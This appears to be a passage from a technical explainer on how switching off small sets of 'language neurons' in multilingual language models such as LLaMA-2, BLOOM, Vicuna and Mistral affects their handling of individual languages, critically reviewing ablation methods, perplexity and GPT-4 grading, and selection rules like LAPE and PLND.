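# How sharply a language model loses one human language when a small set of its neurons is switched off

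## Language neurons, ways of switching them off, and measures of loss

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers train many such models on text in dozens of human languages, and each model uses the same weights for all of them. Researchers have found language neurons in these networks, which are small computing units that respond mostly to one language or to a few related ones. To test whether these neurons matter, researchers switch off the ones for a particular language, called the target language, while the model runs and measure how well the model still handles that language. Several groups have done this since 2024, and some report a large loss after switching off well under one percent of the model's neurons.

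Surveys report the result briefly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the internal parts of language models, write that "intervening on only a tiny fraction could sharply disrupt multilingual performance". This describes an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues switched off 0.13 percent of the neurons in two open models, Vicuna and Mistral. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025), in *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, treat language neurons mainly as a way to steer which language a model answers in. Both surveys cite Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), who make the strong claim in *Language-Specific Neurons* that a model's proficiency in a language depends largely on a tiny share of its neurons. Their evidence is a rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts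 a given text, and worse answers when the model writes freely.

To judge the claim, a reader also needs to know the replacement value and the damage to the remaining languages, and the survey passages on language neurons give neither. The replacement value is the number chosen to stand in for a neuron's activation when it is switched off, since a neuron always has some activation. (In their chapter on steering, Zhang and colleagues do mention that Tang and colleagues chose zero, and they warn of side effects where one component has several functions.) The damage to the remaining languages matters because, if they all collapse along with French, the experiment has located something the model depends on in general, and the label "French neurons" is misleading.

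### The feed-forward layer

The models in these experiments are Transformers. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token position on its own. Let $x$ be the vector that enters the feed-forward block at one position. In the older, plain design the block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\mathrm{act}(xW_1)\,W_2=\sum_j a_j\,w_j ,\qquad a_j=\mathrm{act}(x\cdot k_j),$$

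where $k_j$ is the $j$-th column of the matrix $W_1$, $w_j$ is the $j$-th row of $W_2$, and act is a simple non-linear function. Neuron $j$ is one term of this sum. Its activation $a_j$ is a single number, different at every token, and that number sets how much of the fixed vector $w_j$ the neuron adds to the layer's output. By the count of Tang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of the model LLaMA-2 has about 352,000 such neurons and the 70-billion version about 2.29 million. A tenth of a percent of the smaller model is thus some 350 neurons.

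Most recent models use a gated design, with a third matrix $W_3$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_j g_j\,u_j\,w_j ,\qquad g_j=\mathrm{act}(x\cdot k_j),\quad u_j=x\cdot v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_3$. The gate $g_j$ multiplies a second signal $u_j$, and in this literature "the activation" of a neuron usually means $g_j$ alone. If a researcher sets $g_j$ to zero, the product $g_j u_j$ is zero whatever $u_j$ happens to be, and the whole term drops out of the sum. The other terms of that layer stay as they were. Later layers, though, receive a changed input, and they may soften the damage or make it worse.

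Replacing an activation with a nonzero constant has different effects at the gate and at the product. If $g_j$ is fixed at $c$, the neuron contributes $c\,u_j w_j$, which still varies from token to token because $u_j$ does. The contribution is the same for every token only if the constant replaces the whole product $g_j u_j$. Two experiments that both report "mean replacement" can therefore change the network in different ways. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two sites in Llama-3.1-8B, a gated model with 8 billion parameters. The average activations for different languages are about four times closer together at the product than at the gate, so replacing one language's average with another's makes a smaller change at the product and does less harm.

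Zero is also not the resting state of a gated neuron. The usual gate function, SiLU, computes $z/(1+e^{-z})$ for an input $z$. It is positive for positive inputs, dips to about −0.28 for moderately negative ones and returns towards zero only for strongly negative ones. In Llama-3.1-8B the gate is positive only about a quarter of the time, according to the same paper. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active only when its gate exceeds zero, and they use a score called LAPE to select neurons that are active mostly in one or two languages. A neuron with a negative gate therefore counts as inactive but still contributes to the layer's output.

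### Zero, or an average over which text

Setting a neuron to zero tests how well the model does without that neuron's contribution. But zero may be an unusual value for the neuron, in which case part of the damage comes from the unusual value rather than the missing information. Replacing the neuron's value with its average keeps it closer to its normal range, but the average depends on the text over which the researcher takes it, so the choice of text changes the experiment.

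In an invented example, a model handles seven languages in equal shares, and French is the target language. Neuron P has an average gate activation of 1.4 on French text and −0.1 on text in each of the other six languages. Neuron Q averages −0.1 on French and 0.6 on each of the others.

| Value during French text | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention (average) | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
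| Mean over all text | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Mean over French text | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Mean over the other languages' text | −0.1 | 0.6 |

Setting the gate to its mean over all text makes it the same for every input, whether French or Japanese. This tests how much the model relies on the gate varying at all. The mean depends on the mixture of text in the sample. If nine tenths of the sample were English, the mean would be close to the English mean.

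Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean over French text keeps the average French signal but removes the variation from one French token to the next. If the model gets worse at French after this replacement, the neuron was doing more than marking the text as French. If it hardly gets worse, the model may have been using only a constant French signal from that neuron. When the model processes English, the same replacement adds a French signal that was not there before. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses target-language means in this way to push the output from one language into another.

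Replacing each French neuron's activation with its mean over the other languages shows how the model copes with French when those neurons take the values they would have on foreign text. This does more than remove the French signal, because the later layers now receive a signal typical of some other language. The damage may come from that misleading signal as much as from the loss of the French one. The same paper uses this replacement for its main results. It argues that the replacement fits its way of selecting neurons, which looks for any difference between a neuron's activations in different languages, whereas setting activations to zero fits methods that only check whether the activation is positive.

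The choice between zeroing a neuron and setting it to the foreign mean hardly matters for neuron P, because the two values are only 0.1 apart. It matters more for neuron Q, which zeroing moves by 0.1 from its French average and the foreign mean moves by 0.7. An experimenter who zeroes Q could find it unimportant for French, while one who uses the foreign mean could find it important, without either making a mistake.

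### Perplexity and free generation

The standard measure of loss starts from a real text in the target language. At each position $t$ the tester gives the model the correct preceding tokens and records the probability $p_t$ that it assigns to the token that actually comes next. The negative log-likelihood per token (NLL) and the perplexity (PPL) are then

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t ,\qquad \mathrm{PPL}=e^{\mathrm{NLL}} .$$

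NLL is measured in nats, named after the natural logarithm. A model that spread its probability evenly over eight tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 8, which corresponds to an NLL of 2.08 nats. Adding $x$ nats to NLL multiplies perplexity by $e^x$. If an intervention adds 0.1 nats, perplexity rises from 8 to about 8.8. If it adds 1.7 nats, perplexity rises by a factor of about 5.5, to about 44.

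A given rise in NLL multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor, so raw increases in perplexity are hard to compare across languages. A rise of 0.1 nats adds 0.8 to a perplexity of 8 but 4.2 to a perplexity of 40. Tang and colleagues report raw increases, so a language that the model already predicted poorly can seem more damaged than another with the same rise in NLL.

Both numbers are also averages. An average of 0.1 nats could mean that every token became slightly less probable, or that one token in fifty lost 5 nats, making it about 150 times less probable, while the other forty-nine didn't change. These cases have the same average but affect what the model writes very differently.

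When a model generates freely, it continues from its own output, so a wrong token stays in the context and affects everything after it. If the rare damaged token is the one that would have begun an answer in French, the answer may begin in English, and the most probable continuation is then more English. A language can therefore disappear completely from the output even though perplexity rises only slightly. Conversely, if the probability of the correct token falls from 0.9 to 0.6 at every step, NLL rises by 0.41 nats and perplexity grows by half, but a model that always outputs its most probable token writes the same text as before.

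For this reason, Tang and colleagues measured perplexity and free generation separately. They computed perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. To test free generation, they translated a set of open-ended questions into each language, had the model answer them, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 10.

"Failed generation" is a loose term. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), the researchers deactivated the 1,000 neurons that scored highest on their measure of how much a neuron moves the model's internal representations towards the output language. LLaMA3-8B then produced gibberish for many prompts, but it answered some coherently in English or another wrong language. Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, tended to repeat itself instead. A coherent answer in the wrong language is called language switching, and it suggests that much of the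 model's ability has survived, which gibberish does not. An automatic language detector can catch the switch, but it does not measure the quality of the text. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), a study of steering by language neurons, lists the fluency of the resulting text among the things it leaves largely unexplored.

### Random controls and selectivity

A neuron may fire mostly on French text without the model needing it for French. Zhang and colleagues point out that a later layer may cancel the neuron's contribution, and *CRANE* (2026) criticizes much earlier work for equating selective activation with functional importance. Switching the neurons off directly tests whether the model needs them, provided there is something to compare the result with.

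The simplest control is to apply the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which also shows how noisy the measure is. When Tang and colleagues deactivated random neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the grades GPT-4 gave the model's output fell in three of six languages and rose in the other three, by up to 0.26 points. A change of that size after deactivating language neurons would therefore be little evidence of language loss.

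Comparing language neurons with an equal number of random neurons is not entirely fair, because a replacement can move language neurons much further from their usual values than it moves random ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* therefore draws random neurons from the same layers and shifts each by as many standard deviations as its counterpart among the language neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the random neurons raised the loss on the target language by 0.013 nats on average, against 1.198 for the language neurons. From a starting perplexity of 8, these increases would give perplexities of 8.1 and 26.5. The size of the shift alone evidently does not explain the damage.

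Even so, comparison with a random set does not distinguish language neurons from neurons that are important for everything, since switching off either kind does more harm than switching off a random set. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to measure the harm to other languages as well. In the following invented figures, both languages start at a perplexity of 8, and French is the target.

| Intervention | Rise in NLL, French | Rise in NLL, Vietnamese | French perplexity | Vietnamese perplexity |
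|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron set A | 1.7 | 0.1 | 44 | 8.8 |
| Neuron set B | 1.7 | 1.6 | 44 | 40 |
| Random control | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Sets A and B have similar results in the French columns, but only A is selective. It does 17 times as much damage to French as to Vietnamese, while the ratio for B is about 1.1, which means B damages the model generally.

Selectivity compares the damage to the target language with the damage to other languages. It can be measured as a ratio or a difference, and the two can rank sets of neurons differently. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* divides the average rise in NLL in the target language by the average rise in the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the neurons chosen by both LAPE and the paper's own method raised NLL by 0.265 nats in the target language and 0.001 in the others, a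 ratio of about 203. Switching off the neurons chosen only by the paper's method raised it by 0.295 and 0.004, a ratio of about 75. Measured by difference, the second group is slightly more selective, at 0.291 nats against 0.264. Ratios become unstable when the damage to other languages is close to zero, because a change of a thousandth of a nat can then double or halve them.

An average over the other languages can also hide harm to one of them. If five of six are unharmed and the sixth loses 0.6 nats, the mean loss is only 0.1. Related languages are the most likely to be harmed. Tang and colleagues found that removing French neurons also hurt Spanish. Some of what the neurons do may not involve language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) selected one set of neurons for language and another for culture, and on average only 56.7 percent of the culture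 neurons lay outside the language set. Zeroing a language's neurons may therefore also remove some cultural knowledge, which could look like a loss of language in the target's perplexity without changing the other languages' scores.

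## Entropy-selected neurons in LLaMA-2 and BLOOM

Many later experiments on language neurons use or revise a procedure that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Tang's team ran it on two families of open models, LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. English made up 89.7 percent of the training text for Meta's LLaMA-2, while the other languages in the experiment (Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese) each made up less than 0.2 percent. BLOOM's training text was more evenly mixed, with about 34 percent English, 18 percent Chinese, 14 percent French, 12 percent Spanish, 3 percent Vietnamese and 1.4 percent Indonesian. It included no Japanese, so the team did not test BLOOM on that language. All of the models were base models, trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions.

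### How LAPE selects neurons

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. To compute it, the team ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through the model and recorded how often each neuron's gate exceeded zero. That share of tokens is the neuron's activation probability $p_k$ for language $k$. The next step divides each $p_k$ by the sum over all languages, so that the results add up to one. LAPE is the entropy of this distribution:

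$$p'_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m},\qquad \mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_k p'_k\ln p'_k .$$

Entropy measures how evenly a neuron fires across the seven languages. It ranges from 0 for a neuron that fires in only one language to ln 7, or about 1.95, for one that fires equally often in all seven.

Take two invented neurons, A and B, that both fire on 60 percent of French tokens.

| Language | A: activation probability | A: normalized | B: activation probability | B: normalized |
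|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.60 | 0.171 |
| Spanish | 0.12 | 0.150 | 0.55 | 0.157 |
| English | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.143 |
| Vietnamese | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.143 |
| Indonesian | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.143 |
| Chinese | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.45 | 0.129 |
| Japanese | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.40 | 0.114 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 1 | 3.50 | 1 |

For neuron A, French contributes $-0.75\ln 0.75=0.216$ to the entropy and Spanish contributes $-0.15\ln 0.15=0.285$. English, Vietnamese and Indonesian add 0.092 each, and Chinese and Japanese add 0.055 each. The total is

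$$0.216+0.285+3(0.092)+2(0.055)\approx 0.89 .$$

For neuron B, in the same order of languages, the total is

$$0.302+0.291+3(0.278)+0.264+0.248\approx 1.94 ,$$

which is almost the maximum. B is as active on French as A is, but it is nearly as active on everything else, so LAPE ranks it among the least language-specific neurons in the model.

Tang and colleagues ranked all neurons by this score and kept the lowest 1 percent. The score alone would select many neurons that rarely fire, because the normalization discards the overall rate. A neuron that fired a tenth as often as A in every language would also score 0.89, although it would be inactive on 94 percent of French tokens. They therefore added a threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 the threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half the tokens of at least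 one language. They used the same threshold to assign the selected neurons to languages. Neuron A passes it for French but not for Spanish, so it counts only as a French neuron. A neuron that passes it for both belongs to both, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) states explicitly when restating the method.

*Language Arithmetics* first filters out weakly active neurons, then selects those in the lowest percentiles of entropy. Tang and colleagues seem to have used the same order, since they ended with about 23,000 neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model, a full 1 percent of its 2.29 million. Filtering after selection would have removed some of them.

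These choices leave out some neurons that a reader might call French. For example, LAPE rejects a neuron that fires only on a French construction that appears in one token out of ten. The method also treats gate values of 0.01 and 5 alike, since both exceed zero. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the result depends heavily on the thresholds.

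Which neurons are selected also depends on the languages tested, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a neuron fires equally often on French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese and never on anything else. If the test includes only French and Spanish, the neuron's entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If it includes all four, the same neuron's entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, and it may drop out of the lowest 1 percent.

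### How many neurons each language has

The 1 percent covers all seven languages together, so switching off one language involves far fewer neurons. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Chinese has 5,153 neurons, about 0.22 percent of the total, while English has only 836, or 0.04 percent. The other five languages range from 4,980 (Vietnamese) to 6,154 (Spanish).

The seven counts add up to 34,527 but include only about 23,000 distinct neurons, so the average selected neuron belongs to about one and a half languages. Some of this model's Spanish neurons are also French neurons, and this overlap could explain some of the damage to French when an experimenter zeroes the Spanish set.

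Tang and colleagues suspect that English has so few neurons because it dominates the training data and therefore needs fewer specialized ones. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found a low count for English in every model it examined, and very high shares for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some of them. But the count does not always fall as the amount of training data rises. In BLOOM, adding up the layer-by-layer counts in Tang and colleagues' appendix gives 445 neurons for English and 2,823 for Indonesian, which fits the explanation, but Vietnamese has only 551, fewer than Spanish with 918, although BLOOM was trained on four times as much Spanish. A simpler explanation for English's low count might be that the model partly relies on the neurons it uses for English when it processes French or Vietnamese. Those neurons would then fire in many languages,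 so LAPE would not classify them as English.

Tang and colleagues place these neurons mainly in the bottom and top layers, but the same appendix shows that BLOOM has almost none at the bottom. They suggest that the bottom layers translate each language into a shared internal form and the top layers turn that form back into words. In support, they found that the model's internal representations of the same question in different languages were most alike in the middle layers. The pattern of neurons holds in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, whose second layer has roughly 7,000 language neurons, while layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each. In BLOOM, the first four layers have none, and close to nine tenths of the total are in the last five of its 30 layers.

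### Perplexity after zeroing

In their main test, Tang and colleagues set the activations of one language's neurons to zero and measured the increase in perplexity in every language. They repeated this for each language and arranged the increases in a matrix, with a row for each set of zeroed neurons and a column for each language tested. If the neurons are selective, the large increases lie on the diagonal, where the neurons belong to the language being tested. They found roughly this pattern in LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and in the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. The test text was Wikipedia material from after September 2022, which the models could not have seen in training.

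Removing a language's neurons mostly raised perplexity in that language. The main exception was Chinese and Japanese, where removing the neurons of either language also raised perplexity in the other, and about a quarter of the neurons belonged to both. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the characters shared by the two writing systems.

They also compared LAPE with other ways of choosing the 1 percent of neurons in the 7-billion LLaMA-2. One variant replaced the probability of firing with the neuron's average activation. It separated languages less cleanly, and zeroing its Indonesian neurons, for example, hurt Spanish. Randomly chosen neurons showed no pattern by language. Arseven and Cai's lecture slides on the experiment, *Multilingual Language Models* (2025), describe another variant, which kept neurons with a high activation probability in a language and skipped the entropy step.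 Zeroing those neurons also damaged other languages. This comparison isolates what the entropy step contributes. Neuron B in the example above fires on 60 percent of French tokens, so a rule without that step would select it as a French neuron even though it fires almost as often in every other language.

The remaining method worked on parameters, the individual weights of the network. For each language, the team trained a copy of the model on 52,000 instructions and answers. They then found parameters that changed little in one or two languages and a lot in the others, and set them to zero. This produced no clear pattern by language. The method is only loosely comparable to LAPE, because zeroing 1 percent of the parameters is a different intervention from switching off 1 percent of the neurons, and because it also covered the attention blocks, which LAPE does not. A parameter that barely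 changes during training in French may also be one that the model hardly uses for French, in which case zeroing it would do French little harm.

Tang and colleagues' counts give little support for their claim that neurons in larger models tend to specialize in one language. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the counts for the seven languages sum to about 5,000 across some 3,500 neurons, an average of 1.4 languages per neuron. The average for the 70-billion-parameter model is 1.5. The larger model may show a cleaner diagonal for another reason, such as having more neurons to compensate for those it loses.

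The team tested how the damage grows with the number of neurons only for French, in the 70-billion-parameter model. They raised the share of neurons selected for all languages together from 0 to 10 percent, zeroing the French ones each time. French perplexity rose significantly, while perplexity in the other languages changed little, except in Spanish, where it also rose. Each increase adds neurons with higher entropy than those already selected, so one would expect some damage to a closely related language.

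They report no point at which French suddenly collapses, and the scale of their plot makes one unlikely. In the version that Arseven and Cai reproduce, the vertical axis is marked only up to a perplexity change of 0.3. The paper's other results are raw increases, and if this one is too, the loss is small. From a perplexity of 5, an increase of 0.3 is about 0.06 nats per token. If the axis instead shows relative change, an increase of 30 percent is 0.26 nats. Both are far below the 1.2 nats mentioned earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, in an experiment that used a different selection method and mean replacement. Measured by perplexity, the French neurons in this model are selective, but removing them falls far short of destroying its French.

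### What the model writes

The effect on free generation looks more dramatic. Tang and colleagues show one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model to a prompt in Simplified Chinese, which asks it to describe its feelings and the view as a mountaineer on the summit of Everest. The unmodified model answers in Simplified Chinese. With the Chinese neurons set to zero, it begins in Traditional characters, the older forms still standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. It then writes a full sentence in English before returning to Traditional Chinese, where it replaces two of the characters in the mountain's name with the Latin letters "my" and "ma".

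Tang and colleagues call this a severe degradation. The writing is bad, but the speaker is still on the summit and still excited, and the sentences are still grammatical. Part of what the model lost is the Simplified script, since Traditional characters are also a way of writing Chinese. The team selected the neurons using text in Simplified characters, so some of them may respond to those characters more than to the Chinese language. This is a single example that the team chose as an illustration.

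The systematic evidence comes from GPT-4, which graded the model's answers from 1 to 10. The questions excluded mathematics and programming, and the model always chose its most probable next token, with a mild penalty on repetition. The first row below gives the average grades without intervention. The other rows give the change after zeroing the neurons, calculated from the paper's table.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese | Mean of the other five |
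|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (grade) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 | |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 | −0.48 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 | −0.64 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 | −0.82 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 | −0.62 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 | −0.62 |
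| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 | −0.61 |

Averaged over the six rows, the target language loses 1.39 points and each other language loses 0.63, a ratio of only 2.2. Tang and colleagues had described the effect on other languages as negligible, based on the perplexity results. The random control produced an average loss of 0.005 points, which rules out the explanation that zeroing several thousand neurons of any kind lowers the grades. All 30 changes in languages other than the target are losses, and 25 are larger than 0.26, the biggest change under the random control.

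Related languages account for part of the loss in other languages. When the Spanish neurons are zeroed, French loses 1.62 points and Spanish loses 1.50. When the Japanese neurons are zeroed, Chinese loses slightly more than Japanese. But even without the French-Spanish and Chinese-Japanese pairs, the average loss is still 0.55 points. When the Vietnamese neurons are zeroed, Vietnamese loses 0.96 points, and French and Spanish, which are unrelated to it, lose about a point each.

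The columns give stronger evidence of selectivity than the rows. Each language scores lowest when its own neurons are set to zero, although for French the margin over the Spanish neurons is only 0.07 points. Comparing down a column is also safer because it stays within one language, and GPT-4 may grade some languages more harshly than others. The LAPE sets seem to contain neurons that matter more to their own language than those in the other sets do, along with neurons that matter to the model's writing in general or in several languages.

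It is unclear why perplexity misses this damage. Some of the damage may come from small errors that accumulate as the model continues from its own text. Answering a question also requires abilities that predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article does not, and a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may easily lose them. A later section covers task tests with LAPE neurons, which address this more directly.

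### How far to trust the grades

GPT-4 is the only judge, and even with no neurons switched off, the highest average grade it gives is 4.30 out of 10. Japanese starts at 2.86, so it can lose less than two points before reaching the bottom of the scale, which may partly explain its small losses in the last language column. The table gives no error ranges, so differences like the 0.12 between French and Spanish in the row for Spanish neurons mean very little.

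Language models may be unreliable judges of text outside English. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites an experiment by Fu and Liu in which scores for the same content in 25 languages agreed poorly. The mean Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.3, and it was lower for languages with little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, lists a study that used GPT-4 as a judge and took its evidence of the judge's reliability from MT-Bench, a test in English. Tang and colleagues took their grading method from the paper that introduced MT-Bench.

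A more specific problem is that GPT-4's grades evidently depended little on which language an answer was in. In another experiment, the team tried to make the model answer in the language of the question. Only 40 percent of the unmodified model's answers to Indonesian questions were in Indonesian, yet its answers to those questions had an average grade of 4.16, close to the best in the table. When the team raised the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their average on Indonesian text, the share of answers in Indonesian rose to 99 percent, but the grade rose only to 4.28. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60 to 97 percent while the grade fell from 3.70 to 3.57.

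If zeroing the Chinese neurons makes the model give a good answer in English, GPT-4 may still grade it well, and the true loss of Chinese is then larger than the 1.84-point drop. Lower grades in other languages are also hard to interpret. Even before the intervention, 40 percent of the answers to Vietnamese questions were not in Vietnamese, so a lower grade after zeroing the Spanish neurons may not reflect any loss of Vietnamese. The team could have separated these cases by recording the language of each answer after zeroing, as it did for the answers with raised activations.

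There is still general damage. A judge that disregards language can still give a worse answer a lower grade, and its grades barely changed on average when random neurons were set to zero. But the table measures the quality of answers to questions in six languages, which is only a rough measure of the model's command of those languages.

### Basque before and after further training

The table of grades omits English, the language on which LLaMA-2 depends most. A small study from the Basque Country, Sarasua and Saralegi's *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?* ("Language-specific neurons in LLMs?", 2025), uses perplexity to examine dominant languages directly. It compared Llama-3.1-8B, which is strongest in English, with Llama-eus-8B, a version of the same model with further training in Basque. According to the model's page, *Llama-eus-8B, a foundational sub-10 billion parameter LLM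 for Basque*, this training used about 1.5 billion tokens of Basque and, to preserve the model's English, 300 million from FineWeb, a collection of web text.

Sarasua and Saralegi applied LAPE to Basque, French, Spanish and English, using a million tokens of Wikipedia per language, and selected the 1 percent of each model's 458,752 neurons with the lowest entropy. In both models English had by far the fewest neurons and Basque the most. The further training reduced the number of Basque neurons by about 17 percent and raised the numbers for the other three languages. Sarasua and Saralegi interpret this as a sign that a model needs fewer specialized neurons for a language as it gets better at it. The rise in the other three languages is weak support for this, because LAPE always selects 1 percent of the neurons, so a drop in the number for Basque will tend to raise the numbers for other languages.

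They then set each language's neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity in all four languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the Basque, French or Spanish neurons did the most harm to that same language, but zeroing the English neurons did not do the most harm to English. In Llama-eus-8B, after the model had learned more Basque, the pattern held only for French and Spanish, and no longer for Basque.

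The small number of English neurons might explain the result for English, since zeroing fewer neurons usually does less damage. It cannot explain the result for Basque, which still had more neurons than any other language in the adapted model. Sarasua and Saralegi propose, as an untested hypothesis, that when developers train a model specially for a language, its knowledge of that language spreads over a very large number of neurons, so the few that LAPE finds no longer matter much.

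The unit of measurement may also explain the result. Sarasua and Saralegi compare changes in perplexity across languages, and further training in Basque should lower the model's starting perplexity in that language. The same rise in NLL adds less perplexity when the starting perplexity is lower, so switching off the Basque neurons could raise perplexity by the same proportion as before and still no longer rank first. Comparing changes in NLL would settle this. The study also measured perplexity on the same Wikipedia samples it used to select the neurons, whereas Tang and colleagues used separate text.

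If the hypothesis is right, the result would limit how far the LLaMA-2 findings extend. Each language that Tang and colleagues tested by generation made up less than 0.2% of that model's training data, and a few thousand neurons may be enough to disrupt a language the model knows so weakly. But share of data cannot be the whole explanation, because Basque lost its selective neurons even though its 1.5 billion tokens are only a ten-thousandth of the 15 trillion on which Llama-3.1 trained. Basque differed from the other languages in the adapted model because it came last and made up most of the final stage of training.

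## A summarization collapse from 0.13 percent of neurons in Vicuna and Mistral

In the LLaMA-2 experiments, zeroing a language's neurons made the model's answers worse but did not stop it from answering. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, tested Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-2, and a fine-tuned version of Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. When they switched off about 0.13 percent of the neurons, scores for summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell almost to zero.

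### How the detection rule works

The team's method is called Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection, or PLND. LAPE counts how often a neuron fires in each language, whereas PLND measures how much a layer's output changes when the neuron is removed:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(N\mid h)=\lVert T_{\setminus N}(h)-T(h)\rVert_2 .$$

Here $h$ is the input to the layer, $T(h)$ is its normal output, and $T_{\setminus N}(h)$ is its output with neuron $N$'s parameters set to zero. The neuron's importance is the length of the difference between the two outputs. A neuron counts as French if its importance reaches a fixed threshold for every document in a French corpus.

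Running the model again for each neuron would take too long, so the team calculates the differences from a single ordinary pass. In a gated feed-forward block, removing neuron $j$ deletes the term $g_j u_j w_j$, so the neuron's importance at a given token is $|g_j u_j|$ times the length of $w_j$. If the product $g_j u_j$ is 0.5 and $w_j$ has length 2, the importance is 1. Unlike LAPE, this measure reflects how strong an activation is and counts neurons with a negative gate. But the calculation stops at the layer's own output, so we can't tell from it whether later layers use the neuron's contribution or cancel it.

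PLND also covers the attention blocks. An attention block computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares queries with keys to set a weight for each earlier token, then adds up the values using those weights. A neuron in this block is one column of a matrix that produces these vectors. Removing a query column deletes one term from every query-key comparison, and PLND measures how much the attention weights change. In a feed-forward block it measures the change in the block's output, so the same threshold would mean different things for the two. That may be why the team's released code, DAMO-NLP-SG's *multilingual_analysis*, has separate settings for them. The paper describes a threshold, but the code takes the top-ranked 1,000 attention neurons and 2,000 feed-forward neurons in each layer.

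The rule doesn't compare a neuron's scores across languages. Suppose the threshold is 1. Neuron A scores at least 2 on every French document and 0.1 on documents in other languages, while neuron B scores at least 2 on every document in all six languages of the study. PLND classifies both as French neurons, and B also as an English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian neuron. A method that compares languages can tell A from B. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), for example, looks for neurons that respond differently to text in the target language and text in other languages.

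Requiring a neuron to matter for every document makes the problem worse. The team used 50,000 web documents for French, 30,000 for German, 180,000 for English and 20,000 for each of the other languages. A neuron that only handles French verb endings may well not matter for some short or unusual page. One that processes something found in any text, such as sentence boundaries, is more likely to matter for all 50,000 French documents.

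The 0.13 percent figure is not comparable with the percentages in the LAPE experiments, because Zhao and colleagues count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. In a gated feed-forward block, deleting a column of the matrix that produces $u_j$ has the same effect as deleting the matching row of the output matrix, so a single hidden unit is counted at least twice. By a rough calculation, a model of Vicuna's size has about 1.1 million such neurons, counting the query, key and value columns and two feed-forward matrices, so 0.13 percent would be about 1,400 neurons. By Tang and colleagues' definition, which excludes attention, the same model has about 352,000 neurons.

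### The summarization scores

The test used XLSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries. The model received an article and its title and had to summarize the article in one sentence. The score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that the model's summary and a reference summary share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The team compared the effect of switching off each language's own neurons with that of switching off the same number of random neurons.

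| Model and intervention | French | Chinese | Spanish | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 14.2 | 61.1 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 26.6 |
| Vicuna, random neurons | 14.1 | 61.6 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 26.7 |
| Vicuna, language neurons | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Mistral, none | 15.2 | 56.4 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| Mistral, random neurons | 15.4 | 55.9 | 10.2 | 21.2 | 25.7 |
| Mistral, language neurons | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

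Both models lose about 99 percent of their average score. Every language collapses, so it hardly matters that Chinese alone makes up more than half of each average.

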